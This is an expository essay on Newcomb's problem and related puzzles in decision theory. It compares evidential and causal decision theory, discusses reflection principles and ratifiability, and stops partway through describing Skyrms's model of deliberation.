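# Which version of oneself to defer to when a choice has causal, retrocausal or acausal effects

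## The question, the kinds of dependence and the two standard rules

Newcomb's problem is a puzzle in decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose given what it believes and wants. The physicist William Newcomb devised it around 1960, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in *Newcomb's Problem and Two Principles of Choice* (1969). A person stands before two boxes, one clear and one opaque. She may take the opaque box alone or take both, and she keeps whatever is inside. The clear box holds $1,000. Some time earlier, a predictor forecast her choice. He put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if he expected her to take only that box, and left it empty if he expected her to take both. The contents will not change now. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares 2017) sets the predictor's record at 99% correct.

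| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected both |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

In either column, taking both boxes pays $1,000 more. Yet people who take one box nearly always leave with $1,000,000, while those who take both nearly always leave with $1,000. According to *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two* (Neal 2026), fifty-seven years of debate have produced no consensus.

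Earlier and later versions of the same person disagree about this choice. If someone offers her a contract the day before the forecast that binds her to take one box, she should sign, because signing makes it very likely that the predictor will put a million in the opaque box. Yudkowsky and Soares, citing a 2004 argument by Burgess, observe that even a convinced two-boxer would accept such an offer. But a later self who has seen inside the opaque box takes both, because she then gets $1,001,000 instead of $1,000,000 if it is full, and $1,000 instead of nothing if it is empty. According to Neal, advocates of both leading theories widely accept that verdict when the two boxes are transparent. Supporters of updateless rules, which pick a policy before the evidence comes in, do not.

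The woman at the boxes has signed no contract and cannot see inside. She knows which choice she would have signed up to yesterday, and that she would choose differently if she could see inside. Her wants have not changed. Should she defer to one of these other selves, in the sense of letting that self's beliefs, plan or evaluation settle what she does now, and if so, to which?

Neal spells out the conditions needed for the disagreement. The predictor is part of the physical world and cannot see into the future. The chooser has ample time to think after the predictor fills the boxes, since any earlier thinking might influence the forecast. She plays once, cares only about the money, and values each extra dollar equally. Once she takes her choice as given, nothing she knows about herself should change her estimate of the predictor's accuracy.

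That last condition can easily fail. Neal discusses a vignette by Viger, Hefer and Viger in which an oracle with a 99% record asks a contestant only whether she is a graduate student in philosophy. She is, and she knows that philosophy students overwhelmingly take both boxes, so she can work out before choosing that the opaque box is empty. An outside observer could still truthfully report that the oracle is right 99% of the time, but the contestant's own probability differs from the observer's, and only hers can guide her choice.

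### Three ways for an outcome to depend on an act

Dependence is causal when the act brings about a later outcome. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory*, a student reasons that he will either pass or fail his exam, that studying is wasted effort either way, and that he therefore shouldn't study. He treats the result as fixed, but studying would change its probability. In a similar case in the textbook *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, the chance of passing is 90% with study and 20% without. Counting both the result and the lost fun, the expected utility is 0.1 for studying and −0.6 for not studying.

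Dependence is retrocausal when a later act causes an earlier event. An example would be a letter that arrives on Monday because someone posts it on Tuesday. A predictor who received such letters would need no forecasting skill, since the choice itself would have caused his knowledge of it. Nozick explicitly set backward causation aside when he presented the problem.

In the third kind, acausal dependence, an outcome varies with the act through a shared cause, a shared procedure or a prediction, but the act does not cause it. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of two working calculators on opposite sides of the globe. Someone who enters 6288 + 1048 into one and reads 7336 can be fairly sure what the other would display for the same sum, although neither affects the other.

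Writers disagree about whether all acausal links deserve the same treatment. In the smoking lesion, a stock example, smoking is harmless but a bodily condition, the lesion, causes both a love of smoking and cancer. Yudkowsky and Soares consider the link between smoking and cancer merely statistical, because the lesion contains no model of the smoker and does not respond to her reasoning. They reserve the term "subjunctive dependence" for links between systems that compute the same function, as the calculators do, and extend it to the link between an agent and a predictor who has an accurate model of her. They think an agent should consider such links and ignore the lesion. The usual reply is that the lesion and predictor cases share the structure that matters, because in each, something the agent cannot now affect has already determined whether she gets the large benefit, and her act is only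 a sign of it.

### Evidential decision theory

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the rule that says to choose the act on whose supposition one expects the best outcome. For an act A with possible outcomes O, it assigns the value

V(A) = Σ P(O | A) × U(O)

where U(O) is the utility of the outcome and P(O | A) is the agent's credence, or degree of belief, in that outcome conditional on the act. With a 99% predictor, and dollars standing in for utility, the two options come to:

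- one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 + 0.01 × $0 = $990,000
- both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000

So EDT favours taking one box by a wide margin, and it would still do so with a much less accurate predictor. If the predictor's accuracy is R, taking one box is worth R × $1,000,000 and taking both is worth $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000. Taking one box is therefore the better option whenever R exceeds 0.5005, which is barely better than chance.

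Neal argues that someone with enough money and few enough scruples could beat this low threshold of 50.05% without any unusual technology, by sorting participants into categories. Groups of people differ in most of their habits, presumably including whether they take one box or two. A nearly infallible predictor may well be fantasy, but the low threshold makes it harder to maintain the common complaint, which Neal quotes from the philosopher Arif Ahmed, that no real person will ever face the problem. Nozick thought everyone would take both boxes if the accuracy were only 0.6. Neal would take both himself in such realistic cases, but he doubts that everyone would and expects many people to still take one.

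Two arguments for EDT don't depend on Newcomb's problem. First, EDT needs only conditional probability, which has an exact definition, so it avoids relying on an account of causation when no such account is accepted by everyone. Second, *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice* derives that, on a standard theory of utility, an act's value under EDT equals its desirability. Opponents of EDT must then hold that a rational agent will sometimes choose the less desirable of two acts.

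Causal decision theorists argue that "desirable", in this sense, means "good news", and that good news about a settled matter is no reason to act. In one version of the smoking case, the same textbook describes a woman who believes that a lesion causes both smoking and cancer. Her credence that she will get cancer is 80% if she smokes and 20% if she does not. Cancer subtracts ten units of utility and smoking adds one, so EDT values smoking at −7 and abstaining at −2. Under EDT, she should therefore give up smoking, even though she is certain that this will not protect her from cancer.

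### Causal decision theory

Causal decision theory (CDT) is the rule that says to choose the act that can be expected to cause the best outcome. David Lewis's version, from 1981, averages over causal situations (his own term is "dependency hypotheses"). A causal situation K is a full statement of how the things the agent cares about would depend causally on each act open to her. She does not know which one is actual, so she weights each by her credence in it:

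U(A) = Σ P(K) × U(A & K)

Newcomb's problem has two relevant causal situations. In one the opaque box is full, so that taking it alone would yield $1,000,000 and taking both would yield $1,001,000. In the other it is empty, and the yields are nothing and $1,000. Let p be her credence that the box is full:

- one box: p × $1,000,000
- both boxes: p × $1,001,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000 = p × $1,000,000 + $1,000

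Taking both boxes comes out $1,000 ahead whatever p is. The predictor's accuracy affects the calculation only so far as it helped determine p. By the same reasoning, smoking comes out one unit ahead in the smoking case whether or not the lesion is present.

The two rules differ in a single term. CDT weights a causal situation by P(K), the agent's credence in it. Replacing that term with P(K | A), her credence in it conditional on the act, gives the same values as EDT. Suppose a chooser is fairly sure she will take both boxes and so has p = 0.01. Both rules value taking both boxes at $11,000, but CDT values taking one box at $10,000, while EDT values it at $990,000. She would expect $990,000 if she learned that she was about to take one box after all. The $10,000 is what she would expect to get by leaving the $1,000 behind, with the contents of the opaque box held at whatever they now are.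 Defenders of EDT think it perverse to compare acts by sums that nobody who performed them would expect to receive. Defenders of CDT think that holding the contents fixed is the only way to find out what the act itself contributes.

An older formula for CDT multiplies the utility of each outcome by the probability that the outcome would follow if the agent performed the act, without using causal situations. Gallow, in *Counterfactual Decision Theory Is Causal Decision Theory*, traces it to Robert Stalnaker and to Allan Gibbard and William Harper, and shows that it agrees with Lewis's formula as long as there is always a fact about which outcome each act would produce. It fails when there is no such fact. Suppose someone offers the agent, for $100, a bet that pays $1 if a coin lands heads. If nothing settles how the coin would land, then "she would lose $99" and "she would lose $100" are both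 false. Each gets probability zero, so the formula gives this terrible bet the same value as refusing it. Lewis's formula avoids this problem because its causal situations can specify the chance of each outcome under each act.

### One schema with two settings

A single schema covers both rules:

value of A = Σ P<sub>self</sub>(O given A) × U(O)

The value of an act A is the sum of its possible outcomes' utilities, each multiplied by the probability that a chosen self assigns to that outcome given A. Applying this formula requires deciding which self's probabilities to use and what "given A" means. In evidential decision theory (EDT), the probability of an outcome given A is its conditional probability on the supposition that the agent does A. In causal decision theory (CDT), it is the probability that the outcome would come about if she did A.

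Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, complains that writers in this field call probabilities subjective but rarely mark in their formulas whose probabilities they are. To fix this, he adds to each rule a symbol for the agent's own model of the world. In his notation, an EDT agent and a CDT agent can share one model and still choose differently, because the EDT agent maximises expected utility conditional on the act, while the CDT agent maximises the expected utility that would result if an outside intervention fixed the act.

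One can also keep the reading and change the self. For the selves in Newcomb's problem, with a predictor who is as reliable about contracts as about free choices, the values run as follows (one box first, then both):

| Whose standpoint | EDT | CDT |
|---|---|---|
| Before the forecast, able to bind herself | $990,000 / $11,000 | $990,000 / $11,000 |
| At the boxes, contents unseen | $990,000 / $11,000 | $1,000,000p / $1,000,000p + $1,000 |
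| Has seen a full box | $1,000,000 / $1,001,000 | $1,000,000 / $1,001,000 |
| Has seen an empty box | $0 / $1,000 | $0 / $1,000 |

The two rules give different answers only in the second row. Before the forecast, signing the contract would cause the million to be there, so CDT counts it. Once the chooser has looked inside, the act gives no further evidence about the contents, so EDT counts only the extra $1,000. At the boxes, a CDT agent therefore goes against the earlier self who would have signed the contract, while an EDT agent goes against the later self who will see the contents.

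The first two rows also show that the settings are not wholly independent under the causal reading. The woman at the boxes has gained no evidence about their contents since the day before, but the forecast has now been made and nothing she does can affect it. Adopting an earlier self's standpoint therefore also means adopting its moment in time, including whatever an act could still cause then.

The default in the field is the self at the time of decision. Greene (2013), in *Rationality and Success*, describes standard decision theory as demanding that agents privilege the perspective of the present, and he examines that demand by the expected success of the agents who follow it. The rivals to the present self are these:

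- A later self who knows more, such as the one who has looked into the box. A friend who had looked would give the same advice.
- The self who has just decided. She has learned nothing except her own choice, but that can be informative: having settled on both boxes, she expects to find the opaque one empty.
- An earlier self who planned or promised. Some causal theorists grant that a person should cultivate a disposition to take one box before she meets the predictor, and maintain that taking one box is irrational all the same, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. Not everyone can bind herself in advance, however, and Meacham (2010), in *Binding and Its Consequences*, disputes the common defence that a decision rule is not at fault if it leads to disaster only for agents who cannot.
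- A prior self, meaning a standpoint that lacks some of the agent's present evidence and that she may never have occupied. It ranks policies, which say what to do for each thing she might observe.
- A copy, which is another agent, or the same agent at another moment, that runs the same decision procedure on the same inputs. Two players who know that they think alike, and who must each decide whether to cooperate without any contact, come close to this.

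All of these selves have the same utilities, but they differ in what they know, where they are in time, and what their acts can affect. Changing values raise a different problem, which Pettigrew (2018) discusses in *Choosing for Changing Selves*, following L. A. Paul's work on transformative experience. For example, someone who expects parenthood to change what she cares about must decide whether her present or her future values should govern the choice to have a child. More evidence would not settle that question, since the two selves could agree on every fact and still want different things.

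## Deferring to a later self who knows more

The woman at the boxes knows that her later self, having looked inside, will want both. Her later self will know more than she does now, which is normally a good reason to take someone's advice. Philosophers first worked out how far a person should trust her later self about facts, and then asked whether the same trust should extend to choices.

### Trusting a later self about the facts

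In 1984 Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle that he called Reflection. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, writes it as follows, with Cr₀ for a person's credences now and Cr₁ for her credences at some later time:

Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r

Someone who defers to a later self who knows more should be 80% sure of A, supposing that she will later be 80% sure of it. If she doesn't know what she will later think, her credence now should be the average of the credences she might reach, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. For example, if she expects the morning's news to leave her either 90% or 30% sure of rain, with equal probability, she should be 60% sure tonight.

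In *Belief and the Problem of Ulysses and the Sirens*, van Fraassen (1995) later defends a looser version, on which a person's present opinion must lie within the range of opinions she thinks she may come to hold. He imagines a weather forecaster who announces a 50% chance of rain on the evening news. The forecaster's own manual for handling overnight data gives a figure below 20% by morning, whatever the data show. The evening figure is a bad estimate of the morning one, and the forecaster could have known this from the manual alone.

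Briggs proves the full principle for a person who is certain that she will update by conditionalising and that whatever she learns will be true. To conditionalise is to adopt, on learning some evidence, the credence in A that she now has conditional on that evidence. Briggs also assumes that she knows her own credences, that she is sure conditionalising is the right way to update, and that exactly one of a list of possible bodies of evidence will reach her. Briggs collects every body of evidence that would leave her with credence r in A. Because she will conditionalise, her credence in A conditional on each of these is already r. Because her evidence will be true, supposing that she ends up at r amounts to supposing that one of the collected items is true. Her credence in A on that supposition is an average of numbers that all equal r, so it is r too. In this proof, the later self matters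 only because she will have evidence that the present self would respond to in the same way.

The principle can fail if either certainty is missing. In one case that Briggs collects, from David Christensen, a person knows that she will take a drug that makes people 99% sure they can fly by flapping their arms. She should not become confident now that she can fly. In another, from William Talbott, a person eating spaghetti knows that she will later forget the meal and remember only that she has spaghetti one night in ten, so her credence that she had it that night will be 10%. She should still believe now that she is eating spaghetti. Maher (1992) gives a more everyday example, in which a person rightly discounts the opinions she expects to form while drunk.

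A later self may not be worth deferring to even if her memory is intact. In a case by Frank Arntzenius, monks toss a coin and take a traveller to Shangri-La through the mountains if it lands heads and by sea if tails. If she goes by sea, they replace her memories of the voyage with memories of the mountains. A traveller who goes through the mountains can see where she is and will forget none of it, but once she arrives she will be only 50% sure that her memories are real.

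Most people are neither certain to conditionalise nor likely to go badly wrong. For them Briggs subtracts a correction, D, which measures how far the person expects r to overshoot what true evidence would support:

Cr₀(A | Cr₁(A) = r) = r − D

Suppose she is 90% sure that a magician knows how a coin landed. If he doesn't know, he will guess, and either way he will talk her into complete certainty. If she supposes that she will end up certain of heads, she should now be 95% sure of heads, with 90% coming from the chance that he knows and 5% from the chance of a lucky guess. For forgetting and other changes for the worse, *A Generalization of the Reflection Principle* (Spohn, 2023) adds a companion principle that applies backward in time instead of forward.

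The woman at the boxes needs none of these corrections, because her later self will look inside the box and believe what she sees. She should trust that self completely about the box's contents, and defenders of EDT and CDT can agree on this much.

### From belief to desire

Arntzenius (2008), in *No Regrets*, proposes a parallel principle for desire. Let Des₁(X) be how desirable X is to a person now, all things considered, and Des₂(X) how desirable it will be to her later. Desire Reflection requires that

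Des₁(X) = E₁(Des₂(X))

where E₁ is her present expectation. The principle allows tastes to change. A person may prefer bananas today and know that she will prefer oranges tomorrow. She may not prefer a banana for tomorrow's lunch while knowing that tomorrow morning she will prefer an orange for that same lunch. (People with such preferences are also open to money pumps, series of trades that each look acceptable and together lose money.)

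His argument against EDT needs only a weaker principle, Weak Desire Reflection, which says that conditionalising on new evidence should never by itself produce a violation. To support it, he imagines a friend who starts with the same credences and utilities as the chooser and then learns something more. The friend may give advice but may not share the new information. He argues that the chooser should follow the advice, and that she should also trust how a future self assesses her options if that self differs from her only in having more evidence, because that self is in the same position as the friend.

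Arntzenius then puts a woman called Mary in a small Newcomb problem. The clear box holds $1, the opaque box holds $10 or nothing, and she thinks the predictor is 90% reliable. EDT gives:

- one box: 0.9 × $10 + 0.1 × $0 = $9
- both boxes: 0.9 × $1 + 0.1 × $11 = $2

Mary types her choice into a computer. Before anyone acts on it, she sees inside the boxes. By then she is no longer quite sure what she typed. If the opaque box is empty, she now values one box at $0 and both at $1. If it is full, she values one box at $10 and both at $11. She knew beforehand that she would value both boxes more whatever she saw. If she follows EDT, she types "one box" while certain that she will soon hope she typed "both".

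Arntzenius shows that his example does not need Mary's weak memory, which may look suspicious because forgetting is known to cause trouble for reflection principles. Mary could be unsure of her act at both times and learn only what the boxes contain. Or Rosie, who shares a bank account with Mary, could make the choice, so that Mary cares about it without knowing what it is. To readers who may object that a past act has no expected utility, he replies that the formula still yields a number, which they can take as the value of news about the act.

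### Why EDT fails the test and CDT passes

The mismatch comes from the conditional credences in EDT's formula. Let I range over the things Mary might learn. Her present credence in an outcome O, given an act A, is

Cr(O | A) = Σ Cr(I | A) × Cr(O | A & I)

The credence in O given A that she should expect to have after learning is

E(Cr₂(O | A)) = Σ Cr(I) × Cr(O | A & I)

The first sum weights each piece of information by how likely it is given the act, and the second by how likely it is overall. These weights are the same when the act is no evidence about what she will learn, but in Newcomb's problem it is strong evidence. Suppose Mary thinks she is equally likely to take one box or two, and so thinks the opaque box is equally likely to be full or empty. Her present credence that she gets $10, given that she takes one box, is 0.9. After she looks in the opaque box, this conditional credence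 will be either 1 or 0, and the average she now expects is 0.5. This does not violate van Fraassen's principle, because the averaging rule that follows from it applies to unconditional credences.

With the same even split, the values of the two options are:

| | EDT now | CDT now | Either rule after looking, on average |
|---|---|---|---|
| One box | $9 | $5 | $5 |
| Both boxes | $2 | $6 | $6 |

CDT agrees with the last column because it weights outcomes by unconditional credences. Where an act A and a causal situation K together fix the outcome, the causal value of A is Σ Cr(K) × U(A & K). Evidence can change Cr(K) but not U(A & K). By belief reflection, the expected later value of Cr(K) equals its present value, so the expected later causal value of A also equals its present causal value.

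The proof needs more care in a chancy world, where K and A fix only the chances of the outcomes. Arntzenius assumes that the chooser knows these chances, and that no fact about the world up to the time of the act would alter them once K and A are given. He then relies on the Principal Principle, which says that credences should match known chances. If everything she might learn concerns the world before the act, the expected later value of A is

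Σ Cr(I) × Cr(K | I) × Cr(O | A & K & I) × U(O)

summed over every I, K and O. The third factor equals Cr(O | A & K), because I makes no difference to the chances. What remains of the sum over I is Σ Cr(I) × Cr(K | I), which is simply Cr(K), and the whole expression reduces to the present causal value. The proof does not cover information about what happens after the act, since such information can change Cr(O | A & K) directly. A message from the future could do this, but so could the ordinary news of how things turned out.

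Arntzenius's own example of a baseball bet shows that a bad rule can satisfy Weak Desire Reflection. Harry is 90% sure that the Yankees will beat the Red Sox, and he must take one of two bets. The Yankees bet wins $1 or loses $2, and the Red Sox bet wins $2 or loses $1. If Harry divides the possibilities into "I win my bet" and "I lose my bet" and weights them by his unconditional credences, the Red Sox bet comes out $1 ahead in both. No evidence can change that ranking, so he satisfies Weak Desire Reflection, but he loses an average of 70 cents per bet. His reasoning fails because whether he wins depends on which bet he takes. Arntzenius therefore asks choosers, in normal circumstances, to divide the possibilities in a way they expect to be uncorrelated with their acts. He makes an exception for Newcomb's problem, where the contents of the box are correlated with the choice. An evidentialist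 can fairly object that Newcomb's problem is the case in dispute.

### When "desirable" means "good news"

Schwarz (2008), in *Desire Reflection*, argues that the predictor has nothing to do with Mary's violation. Suppose she can buy a lottery ticket for $1. With a ticket she has a 50% chance of winning $1,000. Without one she has a 0.0001 chance of winning through an administrative error. Buying is worth about $499 and not buying about 10 cents, so she should buy. Later, when she no longer remembers whether she bought a ticket, she learns whether she won. Whether she won or lost, she will hope that she didn't buy one, because she would then be $1 better off. Buying the ticket was still rational, even though she could foresee this.

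A desire principle closer to van Fraassen's original still holds. It says that on the supposition that X will later have desirability x, X should have desirability x now. In the lottery, Mary will value not having bought a ticket at $1,000 only if she wins. Not buying a ticket *and* winning is already worth $1,000 to her. The averaging version fails. An unconditional probability is the average of the corresponding conditional probabilities, weighted by how likely the conditions are, but desirability in EDT's sense does not average this way.

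This case does not refute Arntzenius's proof for CDT. The draw comes after the purchase, so the version of the proof for a chancy world does not apply. The simpler version does apply if each causal situation specifies whether a ticket would win. Suppose Mary thinks it equally likely that she did or did not buy a ticket, and ignore the administrative error. If she learns that she won, she concludes that she had a ticket and would have got nothing without it. If she learns that she lost, there is a one in three chance that she bought no ticket and that a ticket would have won, so CDT values having bought one at about $332. Under CDT, then, she prefers having bought a ticket whichever result she learns, and does not come to hope that she saved the dollar.

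The averaging principle would still fail for EDT if the information were restricted to earlier facts. Arif Ahmed, a leading defender of EDT, gives a counterexample in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014) that uses Simpson's paradox, a pattern in which a relation that holds within every subgroup reverses in the population as a whole. Suppose nine in ten hospital patients on a new drug are severe cases, and nine in ten on the old drug are mild. Among mild cases, 90% recover on the new drug and 80% on the old one. Among severe cases, the figures are 30% and 20%. Overall, 36% of patients on the new drug recover, against 74% on the old. A woman whose brother is in this hospital, and who doesn't know how ill he is, should hope to hear that he got the old drug. If she first learned how ill he was, she should hope to hear that he got the new one, whether his case was mild or severe. Neither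 hope is irrational, although the severity of his illness was settled before anyone treated him.

She would still advise her brother to take the new drug if the choice were his. EDT may give the same advice, because his choosing the drug for himself might not be a sign that he is severely ill. The example therefore shows that Mary's violation is not a problem if "desirable" means "good news", but not that EDT gives bad advice. The argument against EDT has to be about what is worth choosing.

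### The better-informed friend

Schwarz restates the principle in those terms in *Preference Reflection (EDC, ch.7, part 2)*, a later discussion of Ahmed's book. According to General Preference Reflection, a person who prefers A to B conditional on every possible answer to some question should prefer A to B without knowing the answer. Preferring A here means regarding it as more choiceworthy, not necessarily as better news. If the question is what the opaque box contains, taking both boxes is preferable on either answer. Even without a friend who has looked inside, the chooser knows that such a friend would advise her to take both.

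Schwarz also links the principle to planning. Suppose the chooser registers her choice, then learns what is in the box and may switch for a small fee. A follower of EDT would most like to register one box and never switch, but she cannot carry out that plan because she will pay to switch once she knows the contents.

An evidentialist might reply that the lottery is a counterexample to Schwarz's principle. There, too, EDT prefers not buying a ticket conditional on either result, yet everyone should buy one. The principle avoids this counterexample only if a person who supposes that she will win does not then regard the ticket as a waste of a dollar. A causal theorist will say that she shouldn't regard it that way, since the ticket is probably *why* she will win. An evidentialist who takes the supposed win as given will say that the dollar buys nothing. So even before applying the principle,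 the two sides disagree about what it is to prefer something conditional on a piece of information. Ahmed has a further counterexample, about buying armour after a time traveller has reported whether one will survive a battle, but Schwarz expects intuitions about it to divide as they do over Newcomb's problem. Schwarz finds the principle highly plausible but does not have a proof to hand that CDT always satisfies it.

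What a person should do can be judged relative to any amount of information, from only what she now has to all the facts. When all the facts are included, the relevant principle is what Schwarz calls Special Preference Reflection, on which a person who knows that A is objectively better than B should prefer A to B. This version, too, favours taking both boxes, because the chooser knows that doing so is better by $1,000 given all the facts, even though she does not know what all of them are.

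A chooser should defer to her better-informed self only when she knows which option that self would pick. In one example there are three boxes, and she knows that the middle one holds $9. One of the other two holds $10 and the other is empty, but she doesn't know which. A fully informed friend would never recommend the middle box, but she should take it. General Preference Reflection is consistent with this, because neither outer box beats the middle one in both cases.

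### Guidance by actual value

The three boxes come from *Why Take Both Boxes?* (Spencer and Wells, 2017). Spencer and Wells think that taking both boxes is the right choice in Newcomb's problem, but that the usual argument for it rests on the false premise that it is never rational to choose a causally dominated option. One option causally dominates another if it does better in every one of a set of possible states that the agent knows she cannot influence.

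Spencer and Wells introduce their counterexamples with a predictor they call the Frustrater. An agent may take box A, box B or an envelope containing $40. The boxes hold $100 between them. If the Frustrater expected her to take one box, he put all the money in the other, and if he expected her to take the envelope, he put $50 in each. The causal values of the two boxes always add up to $100, so at least one of them is worth $50 or more, and CDT never recommends the envelope. But anyone who settles on a box should expect to find it empty. Spencer and Wells think the agent ought to take the envelope.

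No option in that case causally dominates the envelope, so Spencer and Wells modify the case. The agent now presses a white or a black button, with either hand, and receives the contents of the matching box. One box holds $100 and the other is empty, and pressing with the right hand earns an extra $5. A "Semi-Frustrater" put the $100 in the box matching the button he expected her not to press. He scanned only half of her brain, so he predicts right-handed presses with 90% accuracy and left-handed ones with 50%. Whichever button she presses, and wherever the money is, using her right hand pays $5 more. Yet people who press right-handed average $15, and people who press left-handed average $50. Spencer and Wells conclude that she should use her left hand, even though that option is causally dominated.

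They also give a counterexample without a predictor. A firefighter has worked out the causal value of entering a burning building by each of three doors but has lost the card with the results. She remembers that the middle door scored 9 and that the other two scored 0 and 10, but not which scored which. She has no time to recalculate, so she ought to take the middle door, even if, unknown to her, the right-hand door causally dominates the others.

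A defender of one-boxing will ask why the same reasoning doesn't apply to Newcomb's problem, where the causally dominated option also makes people richer. Spencer and Wells point to a difference in opportunity. One-boxers nearly always choose in a room that contains over $1,000,000, and two-boxers nearly always in one that contains $1,000. Left-handed and right-handed pressers all choose in rooms that contain $105, so only their choices can explain the difference in their winnings.

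The deeper difference, in their view, concerns guidance. The actual value of an option is the value of the outcome that would result if the agent chose it. It can guide her only if she is in a position to know of some option that it has the greatest actual value, and would still be in a position to know this on the supposition that she chooses it. They call this stable access. A right-handed presser lacks it. As soon as she settles on the white button she has reason to think that the money is behind the black one. The woman at Newcomb's boxes has stable access even though she knows the actual value of neither option. She knows that taking both would leave her better off than taking one, and deciding to take both does nothing to undermine that knowledge. Their argument then runs:

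1. If an agent has stable access to the fact that one option uniquely has the greatest actual value, she ought to choose it.
2. In Newcomb's problem she has stable access to the fact that taking both boxes does.
3. She ought to take both boxes.

This is a narrower form of deference than Schwarz's. Special Preference Reflection compares options two at a time. The agent at the buttons knows that pressing white with her right hand is objectively better than pressing it with her left, so by that principle she should prefer the right hand. A friend who had seen inside the boxes would never tell her to use her left hand. Anyone who accepts Spencer and Wells's verdict about the buttons therefore has to limit Schwarz's principles, at least for choices where settling on an option changes one's view of which option is best. The case for taking both boxes still holds under this limit, because the better-informed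 self's advice stays the same after the chooser decides to follow it.

### Whether options have objective values

The second premise is hard to dispute, so a one-boxer has to attack the first. Spencer and Wells see three ways to do this. She could deny that there are facts about what an agent objectively ought to do, or she could accept such facts but deny that they consist in maximising some value. They think either move rejects an assumption that both sides have shared. The third option is to propose a different objective value, and Ahmed suggested one to them. Actual value is what an agent would expect from an act if she knew every relevant fact that her act cannot influence. Ahmed's substitute is what she would expect if she knew only the facts for which her act provides no evidence. In Newcomb's problem, the contents of the opaque box are not among those facts, so the substitute favours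 taking one box.

Spencer and Wells reply with a case called the Frustrater. Suppose that box A holds the $100. Then it seems the agent objectively ought to take box A, whatever she is in a position to know. But her choice is evidence about what the boxes contain, so Ahmed's measure leaves their contents out and ranks the $40 envelope first. The three-box case raises a similar problem. If the agent thinks her hunches are very slightly reliable, her choice becomes evidence about where the $10 is, and the measure ranks the $9 box above the one that holds $10.

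Ahmed and Spencer (2019), in *Objective Value Is Always Newcombizable*, argue that no substitute will work. If options have objective values, an agent who is certain that one option has more than any other should always be permitted to choose it. They show that EDT sometimes forbids her to. According to their abstract, the argument from Newcomb's problem itself fails, and the one that succeeds relies on objective value always being "Newcombizable". EDT and objective value are therefore incompatible. One author is inclined to give up objective value and the other to give up EDT. Schwarz reports that Ahmed thinks there is no such thing as objective rightness.

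Giving up this deference creates a problem outside decision theory. In *One-boxing and objective consequentialism*, Schwarz describes a Newcomb problem in which the boxes contain moral value instead of money, and the agent cares about exactly what she morally should. If the right act is the one that would lead to the best outcome, she knows that she ought to take both boxes, but according to EDT, doing so is irrational. Schwarz considers this unappealing, though not contradictory, and extends the objection to every other theory that recommends taking one box, and to any moral theory with an objective "ought".

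An evidentialist who takes one box can accept almost all of van Fraassen's principle. She trusts her later self about what is in the box, and she agrees that once she has looked she should take both. She can also grant that taking both would leave her $1,000 richer whatever the box contains. But she must deny that knowing this settles what she should do now. In her view, the friend's advice is right for someone who has looked, because that person's choice is no longer evidence about the contents. Her own choice still is, so she must reject General Preference Reflection as a rule for choice. If Ahmed and Spencer are right, she must also deny that there is an objectively best option for the friend to report.

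## Deferring to the self who has just decided

When a person makes up her mind, she learns what she is going to do. If someone predicted her choice, this knowledge can change her credences about facts that were settled before she began to think. For example, once she decides to take both boxes in Newcomb's problem, she expects the opaque one to be empty.

Under CDT this change does not affect what she should do. In other cases, the self who is still deliberating and the self who has just decided rank the acts differently. There is also a different just-decided self for each act she might choose, and these selves can disagree.

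### Death in Damascus

A traveller in Damascus meets Death, who tells her he is coming for her tomorrow. She can stay or go to Aleppo. Death has already predicted her choice and written down the city where he will wait, and she survives only if she is in the other one. She values survival at 1,000 and the trip at −1.

| | Death waits in Damascus | Death waits in Aleppo |
|---|---|---|
| Stay in Damascus | 0 | 1,000 |
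| Go to Aleppo | 999 | −1 |

Let p be her credence that she will go to Aleppo. Suppose Death foresees her leaning so well that her credence that he will be in Aleppo is also p. The causal values are then:

- stay: 1,000p
- go: 999(1 − p) − p = 999 − 1,000p

Going and staying are each worth 499.5 when p = 0.4995. The tie falls just short of one half because of the cost of the trip. Going looks better if p is lower, and staying does if p is higher.

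If she firmly decides to stay, p falls to 0. Staying is then worth 0 and going 999, so she has reason to go. If she firmly decides to go instead, p rises to 1, which makes going worth −1 and staying 1,000. Either decision gives her evidence that she should have made the other one.

EDT avoids this problem because it assigns a value of 0 to staying and −1 to going, whatever she currently expects to do. She will almost certainly die either way, so EDT recommends staying, which saves the fare.

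### Acts that survive the decision

Richard Jeffrey, whose *The Logic of Decision* gave EDT its standard form, later proposed a test that consults the self who has just decided. As Khan (2023), in *Metatickles and Death in Damascus*, describes it, an agent should judge her options by the estimates she expects to have after making the decision, and not by her present ones. An act that still looks best by those estimates is ratifiable. Joyce (2009), in *Ratifiability, Stability, and the Role of Act Probabilities in Decision Theory*, states the causal version of the test. An act A is ratifiable if, for every alternative B,

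U(A ‖ A) ≥ U(B ‖ A)

where U(B ‖ A) is the causal value she would give to B once she had irrevocably decided on A.

In Newcomb's problem, a woman who has decided to take one box is 99% sure that it is full. She values taking it alone at $990,000 and taking both at $991,000, so her decision is not ratifiable. If she has instead decided to take both, she still prefers taking both, so that decision is ratifiable. Jeffrey hoped that requiring ratifiability would let a follower of EDT take both boxes. Once she has decided, the act gives her no further evidence, because the decision has already provided it.

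In Damascus neither act passes. The traveller who has decided to stay values going more highly by 999, and the traveller who has decided to go values staying more highly by 1,001. Khan reports that Allan Gibbard and William Harper, whose 1978 paper she cites for the case, think a theory should give this unstable verdict because neither choice is ratifiable. That may be a fair description of the traveller's predicament, but it doesn't tell her whether to stay or go.

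### Deliberation step by step

Brian Skyrms suggested that she should not jump from a slight preference to a firm decision. In his model of deliberation, she repeats three steps:

1. She works out the causal value of each act from her current credences.
2. She becomes somewhat more confident that she will perform any act worth more than the status quo, which is the average value of her acts, weighted by her credences that she will perform them.
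3. She adjusts her credences about the world to fit, since her leaning is evidence of what the predictor foresaw.

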